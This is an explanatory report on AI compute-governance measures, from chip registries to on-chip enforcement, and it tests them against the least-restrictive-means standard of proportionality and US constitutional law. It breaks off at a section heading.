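# Comparing AI compute oversight measures by the least-restrictive-means test

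## AI computing power and the five ways of overseeing it

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in large buildings called data centres. Governments can oversee advanced AI by monitoring these chips or limiting what people do with them, an approach called compute governance. Proposals range from an official record of chip owners to circuits that stop a chip when its user breaks a rule. Some would expose far more about companies and their customers than others, so the least-restrictive-means test, a legal test of whether a milder measure would serve the same goal well enough, is relevant here.

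### Chips, data centres and cloud providers

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100 is the best known and was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s. The world's stock of AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

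Chips on this scale need a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which was large in early 2024, would use more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. It no longer holds the record, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

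Many firms that use these chips do not own them. They rent them by the hour from cloud providers, which own the data centres and give customers access over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta are major cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of it on other companies' machines. A complete list of chip owners would therefore leave out much of what a regulator might want to know about chip users.

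### Training, inference and FLOP thresholds

A training run is the process by which an AI model learns. Chips process a vast body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips working together, often for more than 100 days. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

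Running the finished model is called inference. Answering one chatbot question takes very little compute compared with training, and a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes far more. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many developers now also scale up the compute used at inference time, so that a model does more calculation before it answers. A model's performance therefore depends only partly on the compute used to train it.

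Training runs are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A run's total can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, according to Epoch AI. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in real use, well below its peak, a developer would need more than 50,000 of them to reach Grok 4's total in nine months. Large training runs are hard to hide partly because a developer cannot easily use a much smaller cluster for longer instead.

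A FLOP threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers a duty under a law or agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The threshold picks out a small group of models for closer attention, on the assumption that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous. Developers may still train models above the threshold, whereas a cap is a limit that no training run may exceed.

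The assumption behind thresholds holds only roughly. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of today's largest training run will be only a tenth of the largest run's compute in about seventeen months.

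### Why compute attracts regulators

Besides compute, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and almost impossible to withdraw once published. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and only one user can use a given chip's capacity at a time.

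Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute because big data centres need land, permits, cooling and power lines, and some are visible from space. Epoch AI has no legal power to demand information, but by September 2026 its *AI data centers* tracker had used satellite images and permit records to cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. This method can miss data centres built underground or inside other industrial facilities, and an image of a roof does not show whether the machines below are training an AI model or hosting a website.

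Compute can also be withheld. Whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect a user from it, and a manufacturer or government can block its sale to a given buyer. Compute can also be counted in a way that skill and ideas cannot, because chips have known specifications and cloud providers already track chip-hours for billing.

Overseeing AI compute is practical because so few firms make the chips that a rule binding a handful of companies can reach most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. For the most advanced ones, it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute.

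Compute oversight is less effective at controlling how finished models are used. If someone steals a model's weights, or its developer publishes them, people can run the model on small amounts of hardware in many places. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so dangerous capabilities may come within reach of clusters too small to notice. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favour compute governance, add that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned."

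### Five measures

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which advanced AI chips, and where. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, each chip has a unique identifier, and chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger that auditors can check. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is at its recorded location, can supplement these reports.

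Customer verification requires cloud providers to establish who is renting their compute. It copies the know-your-customer (KYC) rules under which banks check the identity of account holders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version that covers the customer's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose for the rental.

Under aggregate usage reporting, a cloud provider or AI developer tells the regulator how much compute someone has used, either as a total or only when the total crosses a threshold. The report does not describe the computation. Providers' billing systems already contain much of the data needed.

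Workload classification means inferring what kind of work a group of chips is doing without reading the customer's code or data. Training and inference leave different traces. Chips serving a chatbot constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips training a model mostly read data stored nearby. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip. Its classifier first separates AI work from other computing, then training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses telemetry, the operating readings that chips produce as they run.

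On-chip enforcement builds the rule into the chip's hardware or firmware, so that the chip blocks or limits work that breaks the rule. In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation, and the holder must renew it with a valid licence. Attestation is a milder, related measure that informs a regulator without blocking any work. The chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its state or its work.

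The five measures cover where the chips are, who rents them, how much they are used, what kind of work they do, and whether that work may run. Several can operate through the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records, verify what customers tell them and in some cases cut customers off, much as airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding.

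### Five goals

Whether a measure is adequate depends on what a government wants it to achieve. Five goals recur in the proposals, and the people trying to get around the rules differ for each goal.

1. Stop the diversion of restricted chips. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and diversion happens when chips that were sold lawfully end up with a buyer who may not have them. One estimate, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites as highly uncertain, is that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Export controls do not in themselves give officials a way to check where a chip goes after its sale.

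2. Know how much AI compute exists and who holds it. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so public totals come from earnings statements, analysts and press reports. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. No one need be cheating for this goal to matter, since a government also needs the figures to plan.

3. Keep barred or malicious customers off rented compute. A company that cannot lawfully import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. Epoch AI credits Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but that figure omits whatever they rent offshore.

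4. Find large training runs that developers should have declared. Here the evader may be an ordinary firm that wants to avoid cost or scrutiny. Ansari observes that the compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

5. Hold training to an agreed limit, including between states. Some treaty proposals would cap the compute in any one training run, and one would have chips halt when they reach the cap. The possible cheat is now a government, with intelligence services and control over its own territory. Each side must also be able to convince the other that it is complying. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

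The fourth and fifth goals are easy to confuse. A regulator that discovers an undeclared training run a week after it ends has met the fourth goal and can impose a fine. But it may be too late to meet the fifth, because the trained model already exists and its owner can copy it.

### One rental under each measure

A firm that rented 4,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 30 days would be using 500 servers, which draw about 5 megawatts and provide about one part in 4,300 of the world's AI compute. If the chips ran continuously at the speed assumed above, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over 40% of the EU's threshold.

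With a chip registry, the regulator could see that the provider owns these 4,000 chips and keeps them in a particular building. The rental would not change the entry, because the chips never move or change hands, and the entry would not name the renter. If the provider had secretly shipped the chips abroad instead, a location check could expose the mismatch with the registry.

Customer verification would give the provider each customer's name, owners and stated purpose. If the customer or its owner were on a list of barred customers, the provider could turn it away before it used any chips. Once accepted, a customer could run anything, even work that didn't match its stated purpose.

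Aggregate usage reporting would put the firm's use at 2.88 million chip-hours, or at most about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rule required reports only above 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator would receive no report. The firm could also rent the same amount from each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Its total would then pass 10²⁵ FLOP, though no single provider would record that much. A report that named the firm would be commercially sensitive, since a competitor could use it to judge the scale of the firm's work.

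Workload classification could show that the chips spent, say, 26 days on training and four on inference, or that they ran a climate simulation rather than AI work. It would not show what the model was learning. Heim and colleagues write that providers cannot currently verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

Of the five methods, only on-chip enforcement could interrupt the job from inside the machine. Chips with a combined allowance of 10²⁴ operations would stop after about a week, and the firm would need a new licence to continue. With an allowance of 10²⁵, they would run the full 30 days and the firm would notice nothing. The allowance would apply in the same way to training dangerous and harmless models, unless the chip could also detect what kind of work it was doing.

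## What the least-restrictive-means test requires

In the rental example, a chip registry barely burdens the customer, while an on-chip limit can stop the customer's work entirely. When a government limits people's rights for a public goal, courts in many countries compare measures that differ in this way using the least-restrictive-means test, also called the necessity test. Judges disagree about how well a milder measure must serve the goal, and their view on this often decides the case.

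### Necessity within proportionality review

Necessity is one stage of proportionality review. A court first checks that the government has a legitimate aim. It then considers suitability, or whether the measure helps to achieve that aim at all. At the necessity stage, it looks for a milder measure that would also achieve the aim. Finally, it weighs the measure's benefits against the harm to people's rights, which is called balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense.

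Suppose a government made cloud providers verify every customer to stop barred companies from renting chips. The aim is legitimate, and identity checks would help achieve it. A court would then ask whether a milder measure, such as checking only large rentals, would be enough. If not, it would ask whether the benefit justified collecting every customer's details. Strasbourg Observers (2013), a blog on the European Court of Human Rights, explains that in the orderly version of this review, which many scholars favour, a measure that fails any stage is unconstitutional and the court goes no further.

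In *Necessity and proportionality*, the legal scholar Bilchitz (2014) sets out how three influential courts word the necessity stage. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in a 1994 cannabis case that a law is necessary if the legislature had no other means that was "equally effective" and less harmful to fundamental rights. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a measure should impair a right "as little as possible." In Israel, the government's means must "injure the individual to the least extent possible." Only the German wording specifies how effective the alternative must be.

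Bilchitz calls this family of formulas the strict interpretation of necessity. Its main theorist is the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who treats rights as principles that the state must realise as far as the facts and the law allow. Alexy describes the test as "simply a ban on unnecessary sacrifices of constitutional rights." A sacrifice is unnecessary if another measure would serve the goal equally well and do less damage to the right.

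### The four components of a necessity inquiry

Bilchitz divides the inquiry into four components. A court identifies the possible alternatives, works out how effectively each would achieve the goal, estimates each one's impact on the right, and compares the results. He argues that every component involves value judgments.

Bilchitz prefers to count only practically feasible measures as alternatives. A city could carry its commuters in overhead cable cars, for example, but the expense means that this option is no argument against another transport policy. He warns, though, that a government could cite lack of money or public hostility against every alternative. South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a similar claim in *S v Williams* (1995), a case on the whipping of young offenders. The state said that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The court accepted that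 resources mattered but examined the options itself, including community service and correctional supervision, and struck the punishment down. Feasibility matters for compute oversight too, because a chip mechanism that nobody has built is not yet an alternative to other oversight measures.

The strict interpretation keeps only alternatives that achieve the goal as effectively as the measure under review. A measure's impact on a right depends on what the right protects, since an intrusion can affect something central to the right or something marginal. Alexy grades intrusions as minor, moderate or serious, but Bilchitz doubts that courts can be exact about this.

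The final comparison is easy if a milder alternative is as effective as the government's measure, but much harder if the alternative is somewhat less effective.

### Two complaints about the strict interpretation

The strict interpretation can be too demanding, because someone can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure. The American judge Harry Blackmun remarked in 1979 that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could not. Bilchitz discusses a German case about compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets, which Alexy thought were obviously justified. The state could have made manufacturers help pay for a public education campaign instead. Bilchitz thinks a campaign would probably have worked better, so a court applying the strict test might have to strike down the warnings. Even the right kind of warning could be challenged on the grounds that it could have been a little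 smaller.

Courts avoid such results by making the test easier to pass in other ways. Some Israeli judges have presumed that a statute is valid unless its challenger shows a clear alternative. Canadian courts have found it enough that the government had a "reasonable basis" for believing its measure was necessary. In the same cannabis decision, the German court gave the legislature some discretion to judge necessity. Bilchitz objects that rights get little protection when a court announces a strict test and then defers to the government on whether it has passed.

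He also complains that the test can be too lenient. Two policies rarely have equal effects, so a court that takes "equally effective" literally will almost never find an alternative to a law. In another German case, the government had banned the sale of sweets made mostly of puffed rice and cocoa powder, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban, reasoning that a label would protect shoppers equally well. But some shoppers don't read labels, while a ban prevents every mistaken purchase, so the court must have applied a looser standard than literal equality.

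Each complaint depends on a different reading of the same phrase. A judge who reads "equally" loosely can find an alternative to nearly any measure, while a judge who reads it exactly can rarely find one. Bilchitz fears that courts will pick whichever reading produces the result they want.

### Equally effective, or effective enough

In *Necessity* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends the strict reading. He compares the legislature's task to climbing a ladder, starting with the mildest measure and going up only until it reaches one that achieves the purpose. A law fails the test only if a milder one is capable of "equally advancing the law's purpose." According to Bilchitz, Barak also excludes alternatives that cost the state more, and leaves both costlier and less effective options to the balancing stage. This makes the necessity test easy to pass,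 and Barak accepts that balancing then becomes the most important part of the review.

Yet Barak also uses the puffed-rice case as an example of the necessity test, and describes labelling and the ban as equally efficient. That description is hard to reconcile with a demand for exact equality, unless the goal was only to give shoppers a fair chance of knowing what they were buying.

The moderate reading comes from *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), a Supreme Court of Canada case about photographs on driving licences. In the passage Bilchitz relies on, Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin warns against taking equal effectiveness "to an impractical extreme." The test is whether a less drastic measure would achieve the government's objective "in a real and substantial manner." The government's measure can therefore fail the test even if the alternative is less effective, provided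 that the alternative is adequate.

### The Beit Sourik barrier case

The two readings led to different results in the Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). The army was building a barrier in the occupied West Bank to keep attackers out of Israel, and Palestinian villagers challenged about 40 kilometres of the route. Near the villages of Beit Likia and Beit Anan, the military commander wanted the barrier to take in Jebel Muktam, a ridge that overlooks a major road to Jerusalem. The Council for Peace and Security, whose members included retired senior officers, supported a different route that would leave the villagers with much more of their farmland.

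Everyone agreed that the alternative route was milder, but the experts disagreed about whether it was as safe. The judges, who had no military expertise, gave special weight to the opinion of the commander responsible for security, so they assumed that the alternative would provide somewhat less protection.

The court applied the strict reading. It asked whether the alternative would meet the security objective "to the same extent" as the commander's route and found that it would not, so the commander's route passed the necessity test. The court then struck down the route at the balancing stage. The fence would have cut off more than 13,000 farmers from thousands of dunams of land (a dunam is a tenth of a hectare) and from tens of thousands of trees. The army offered gates and permits, but only two daytime gates along that stretch. The court called the difference in security between the routes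 "minute" compared with this harm.

Bilchitz would have decided the case one stage earlier, at the necessity stage. On the moderate reading, the commander's route was not necessary, because the alternative route protected Israelis in a real and substantial manner and did much less harm to the villagers.

The route fails under either reading of necessity because the court used a comparative form of balancing. Under this "relative" form, a measure is disproportionate if giving up a little of its benefit would greatly reduce the harm. Bilchitz makes almost the same comparison but treats it as part of necessity. The choice of reading matters most when an inquiry stops at necessity, or when judges balance without comparing alternatives. In this case, the strict reading alone would have allowed the army to build its fence between the farmers and their trees.

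### Does the moderate reading smuggle in balancing?

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, thinks weighing a loss of effectiveness against a gain for rights belongs in the balancing stage. He accuses Canadian courts of doing it before that stage, "under the guise of a seemingly value-neutral category." He warns that judges who do this may deceive themselves about how much they are deciding, and he expects it to make their rulings less predictable.

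Bilchitz replies that necessity was never neutral, because judges already make value judgments when they decide which alternatives are feasible and how serious an intrusion is. He concedes that the moderate reading contains some balancing, but only between different ways of reaching one goal. At the balancing stage, a court decides whether reaching the goal is worth the harm at all. Grimm's own example of a law that lets police shoot someone dead when this is the only way to protect property shows why courts need both stages. The law passes the necessity test because no milder measure would save the property, and only balancing can show that property isn't worth a life.

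This reply answers the charge that the stages collapse into one, but it leaves it partly unclear how the moderate reading works. Under McLachlin's threshold standard, the government's measure fails if any milder option achieves the goal in a real and substantial way. Bilchitz's final formula also has the court ask which feasible option is best overall, so a harsher measure could survive if it were far more effective than an adequate milder one. He does not say how much added effectiveness would justify a greater intrusion on rights. The threshold version is easier to apply consistently because it requires only a judgment about what counts as adequate, which can be made before comparing intrusions.

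### Adopting a milder measure or only considering it

The European Court of Human Rights has no settled rule on less restrictive means. Strasbourg Observers notes that the court rarely treats necessity as a separate stage and usually counts the existence of a milder measure as one factor in an overall balance. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the court went further and held that a state must rule out any alternative that would do less damage "whilst fulfilling the same aim." Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, distinguishes this duty to adopt the milder measure from a weaker duty to consider it, and finds both in the court's judgments.

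Sometimes both appear in the same judgment. In *Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey* (2018), security forces had killed the applicants' children. The local governor refused to let the parents bury them in the city of Siirt, citing disturbances at the cemetery. The parents proposed another city, Batman, and the authorities refused without giving reasons. Officials buried the bodies elsewhere at night, without a religious ceremony or the parents present. The court repeated the *Nada* principle, which requires a state to adopt the milder measure, but it found a violation because nobody had properly considered the alternatives.

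Judge Lemmens agreed with the outcome but objected to the principle. Taken literally, it would leave a government only one lawful option in any situation, the mildest. The Strasbourg court normally allows states a "margin of appreciation," or room to choose among acceptable policies. Lemmens would treat the failure to adopt a milder measure as one factor among others. But he thought that for measures as egregious as these, the failure even to consider alternatives was enough to establish a violation.

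A duty to consider alternatives is easier for governments to meet, but judges still have to decide whether the government considered them seriously. In another 2018 case, Hungarian police banned a small trade union protest on the road to Budapest airport. The majority held that the police should have looked for other arrangements, but three dissenting judges answered that the police had suggested another location. Lavrysen observes that a court can't assess the quality of a government's reasoning without forming its own view of the alternatives.

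The European Court of Human Rights can also be lenient when it considers an intrusion slight. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it upheld rules that ended anonymous use of mobile phones. These rules closely resemble identity checks on cloud customers. According to De Hert and Bouchagiar's *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test* (2021), the court found only a limited interference with privacy and relied on the safeguards in German law.

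### Strict necessity in EU data protection law

For personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union permits limits on privacy and data protection "only in so far as is strictly necessary." EDPS's *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) turns the case law into a checklist for lawmakers. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the EU's own data protection authority. The checklist has four steps:

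1. Describe the measure in detail, including whose data it covers, who will see the data and for how long.
2. Identify the rights that it limits.
3. Define its objective, with evidence that the problem is real.
4. Choose the option that is effective and least intrusive.

Balancing comes only after the necessity test, and a measure that fails that test should be redesigned. The EDPS acknowledges that courts sometimes combine the two tests or reverse their order.

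Under the EDPS's "strictly necessary" test, alternatives must be "real, sufficiently and comparably effective," which is closer to the Canadian standard than to the exact equality of Barak's strict reading. Several measures can count together as one alternative, so two mild measures may show that a harsh one is unnecessary. Like Barak, the EDPS leaves cost savings to the balancing stage. It also asks lawmakers to justify each part of a measure separately. A duty to collect some data may be necessary while a long storage period is not, and official access to the stored data is a further intrusion that needs its own justification.

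All this applies to information about identifiable people. The names of a cloud customer's owners and staff are clearly covered, but a count of the chips in a company's warehouse generally is not.

### Strict and exacting scrutiny in the United States

American courts apply versions of the same test without using the four-stage review. The most demanding is strict scrutiny, which applies, for example, to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive means of serving it. Courts have used a somewhat milder standard, exacting scrutiny, for laws that force people to disclose their associations.

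The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, and nearly all had to file the lists. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that exacting scrutiny requires narrow tailoring but not the least restrictive means. The government must fit its demand for information to its actual need and show why less intrusive alternatives would not work.

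California could instead have asked for a charity's donor list by letter or subpoena when it suspected that particular charity. The trial court had found no case in which having a list before an investigation began had helped the state's enforcement work. California had promised to keep the lists confidential, but nearly 2,000 of them had appeared on its public website. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It concluded that blanket collection mainly made the state's work easier, and that this could not justify the burden on donors. The dissenting judges objected that most of the charities had not shown that disclosure would expose their donors to reprisals.

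The six justices in the majority did not agree on the standard. Three supported exacting scrutiny, Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and two saw no need to choose because the law failed under either. *Bonta* also concerns donors' freedom of association, a right that a company renting chips may be unable to invoke. The distinction between collecting everyone's records in advance and requesting particular records on suspicion is still relevant to compute oversight, where a regulator could do either.

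### How the definition of the goal can decide the result

The Canadian licence case shows how much the test's result depends on the government's stated aim. Alberta had required photographs on driving licences since 1974 but exempted religious objectors until 2003. Members of a Hutterite farming colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to be photographed. They proposed licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification.

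The proposal looks adequate if the goal was safe roads, since the claimants had driven under the exemption for almost 30 years with no evidence of harm. But the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a different goal, minimising identity theft by holding a photograph of every driver. A complete photo bank would let the province make sure that nobody held two licences under different names, and any exemption would leave a gap. *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, the Asper Centre's summary of the case, explains that a government that wants photographs of all drivers has no milder alternative. The judgment against the colony also introduced the moderate standard and cautioned against defining goals too exactly. Justice LeBel argued in dissent that an alternative could be legitimate even if it no longer achieved the objective "in its complete integrity."

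A goal can also be too broad. If a government wanted only to "make AI safer", almost any measure would contribute something, and the mildest would count as the least restrictive means however little it did. Bilchitz wants courts to interpret a law's purpose in good faith, which helps only if the government has stated that purpose clearly.

If a government defines its goal for compute oversight as knowing what every AI chip is doing at every moment, reports of total usage could never be adequate, and the government would have ruled out this milder measure before comparing anything. The same reports could plausibly be adequate if the goal were to find large training runs that developers have not declared.

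## How to judge intrusiveness and risk reduction

Once a government has defined its goal, the least-restrictive-means test requires judging how intrusive each measure is and how much it advances that goal. No published study appears to rank the five compute measures on both. The two scales below combine court rulings with the practical questions a regulator would have to ask, and other criteria could produce a different ranking.

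### Six criteria for intrusiveness

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) ask lawmakers to assess the "scope, extent and intensity" of an interference with privacy before they weigh it against the benefits. For compute oversight, six criteria assess similar features of a measure, as well as its effect on the freedom to use a chip at all.

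| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Totals and billing records | Signals that reveal the type of work | Code, training data or model weights |
| Identification | Nobody | A company | Named people |
| Uninvolved users | Only users under suspicion | All users above a size threshold | Every user |
| Continuity | Once per sale or contract | Periodic reports | Constant readings, kept for later searches |
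| Restraint | Observes only | A person can refuse or cut off a customer | A machine stops the work automatically |
| Other uses | Answers one fixed question | Creates records that officials could reuse | Creates a power that a software update could redirect |

A measure can be mild on one criterion and severe on another. For example, an on-chip limit might send no information to anyone but still stop a lawful computing job.

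### What a cloud provider can see

More law addresses the kind of information than any other criterion. Lisa Lu's note *Compute Monitoring* (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines which demands on cloud providers the US Constitution would allow. Lu starts by noting that providers' billing records show how much compute a customer used, but that providers may know nothing about the work itself.

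Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their stored data and keep the keys. A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, though, which leaves the data exposed during processing. Confidential computing protects it at that stage by running the work in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read. In Amazon's version, staff doing maintenance can use only a short list of commands, none of which gives them access to customer data. The three companies' contracts also restrict when they may look at customer data.

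A provider could report chip-hours immediately, but handing over the code or training data of a customer who uses these protections would require it to redesign its service and break its promises. Lu concludes that the government can probably demand routine usage figures and transaction data, such as names and payment details. Requiring providers to judge what a customer's model could do is constitutionally doubtful, and forcing them to build decryption tools would probably be unlawful.

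### Searches under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies, so Lu first asks whether a provider that examines a customer's work is acting for itself or as the government's agent. Courts have addressed this question mostly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that a platform that chooses to search is still a private party. By analogy, a cloud provider could report a suspicious training run that it already knew about without becoming a government agent. If a law required the provider to search customers' training data, which no major provider is known to do now, a court could well treat the search as the government's own.

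Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that opening the file without a warrant goes beyond the company's private search, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it. A workload classifier would produce this kind of automated alarm, so officials could not count on following it up without a warrant.

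Lu then asks whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Many scholars compare encryption to a lock on a briefcase, which courts protect. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives no legal protection against someone who translates it. Lu sides with the scholars who answer that people can learn a foreign language but can't guess a good encryption key. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Lower courts disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting terms of service, though Lu doubts that the big providers' current terms go far enough to have that effect.

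The third-party doctrine is the main obstacle for customers. It removes Fourth Amendment protection from information people voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu compares usage logs and billing data to the dialled numbers, which the telephone company recorded for its own purposes, but expects encrypted content to stay protected.

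The U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained phone-location records from Google, and the government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up any privacy in them by switching on Google's location service. The Court disagreed, holding six to three that obtaining the records was a search. It distinguished the bank and telephone cases without overruling them, and compared the location records to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers.

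Commentators differ on how much of the doctrine is left. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson calls it "on life support." NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) is more cautious and finds serious doubt about the doctrine's future for digital information, but also many open questions.

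For compute, *Chatrie* strengthens Lu's conclusion about content, because a customer's code and data on rented machines are much like documents on Google's servers. Total chip-hours still look like bank records, since the provider creates them for billing and they reveal little. Detailed telemetry falls somewhere between the two. The Court relied heavily on the fact that phones are indispensable to daily life, and a 4,000-chip cluster is not. But the Court has also protected records that phone companies keep for their own business, because those records reveal so much.

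A search can be lawful, but it normally requires a warrant based on evidence that the particular records will help to show a crime. A regulator with grounds to suspect one customer could get such a warrant, but not one covering every customer in advance.

### Compelled reports and compelled code

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a mandatory report is a form of speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards a court might apply. Few laws survive the first, strict scrutiny. The intermediate standard, *Central Hudson*, covers commercial speech and requires that a rule directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient, *Zauderer*, lets the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if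 they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

Lu expects *Zauderer* to cover a report of when a training run happened and how much compute it used, but it would less easily cover a duty to say whether a model could help hackers. A provider would have to decide which activities count as malicious and guess at the abilities of a model it cannot inspect, so its answer would be an opinion. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 that depended partly on such capabilities and did not explain how to determine them.

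Courts have since made *Zauderer* a less secure basis for disclosure rules. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. But the judge applied the tougher *Central Hudson* standard and warned that the challenger, Elon Musk's company xAI, might still win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

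The same court's ruling in a climate case on 9 November suggests how it might treat AI reporting duties. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court let California require companies to disclose their direct emissions. It blocked duties to report climate-related risks and emissions from elsewhere in a company's supply chain, finding them likely unconstitutional. A count of chip-hours is closer to a company's own emissions, while an assessment of a model's dangers is closer to a climate-risk report. The Supreme Court may soon change the rules again. In June it asked the government for its views on *PhRMA v. O'Day*, another mandatory-disclosure case, and Morgan (2026) describes the request as a sign that the Court is considering taking the case.

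Lu's remaining argument is that forcing cloud providers to build a back door into their encryption would compel speech. Apple raised the same objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software that would bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the matter. Earlier rulings had treated encryption code as a means of expressing ideas, at least among academics, but critics reply that code which merely performs a function is not speech. Lu answers that cloud providers' encryption expresses their public commitment to privacy, so a forced back door would make them contradict themselves. Strict scrutiny would then apply, and the requirement would probably fail that test because it would expose everyone's data to catch a few users, who could add their own encryption anyway.

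The claim that encryption expresses a company's values is the weakest part of this analysis, because it would let a company turn almost any product feature into protected speech by advertising it. The points about breadth and easy evasion are stronger, and they count against a back door in a necessity test whether or not code is speech.

### How the EU's top court matches data to goals

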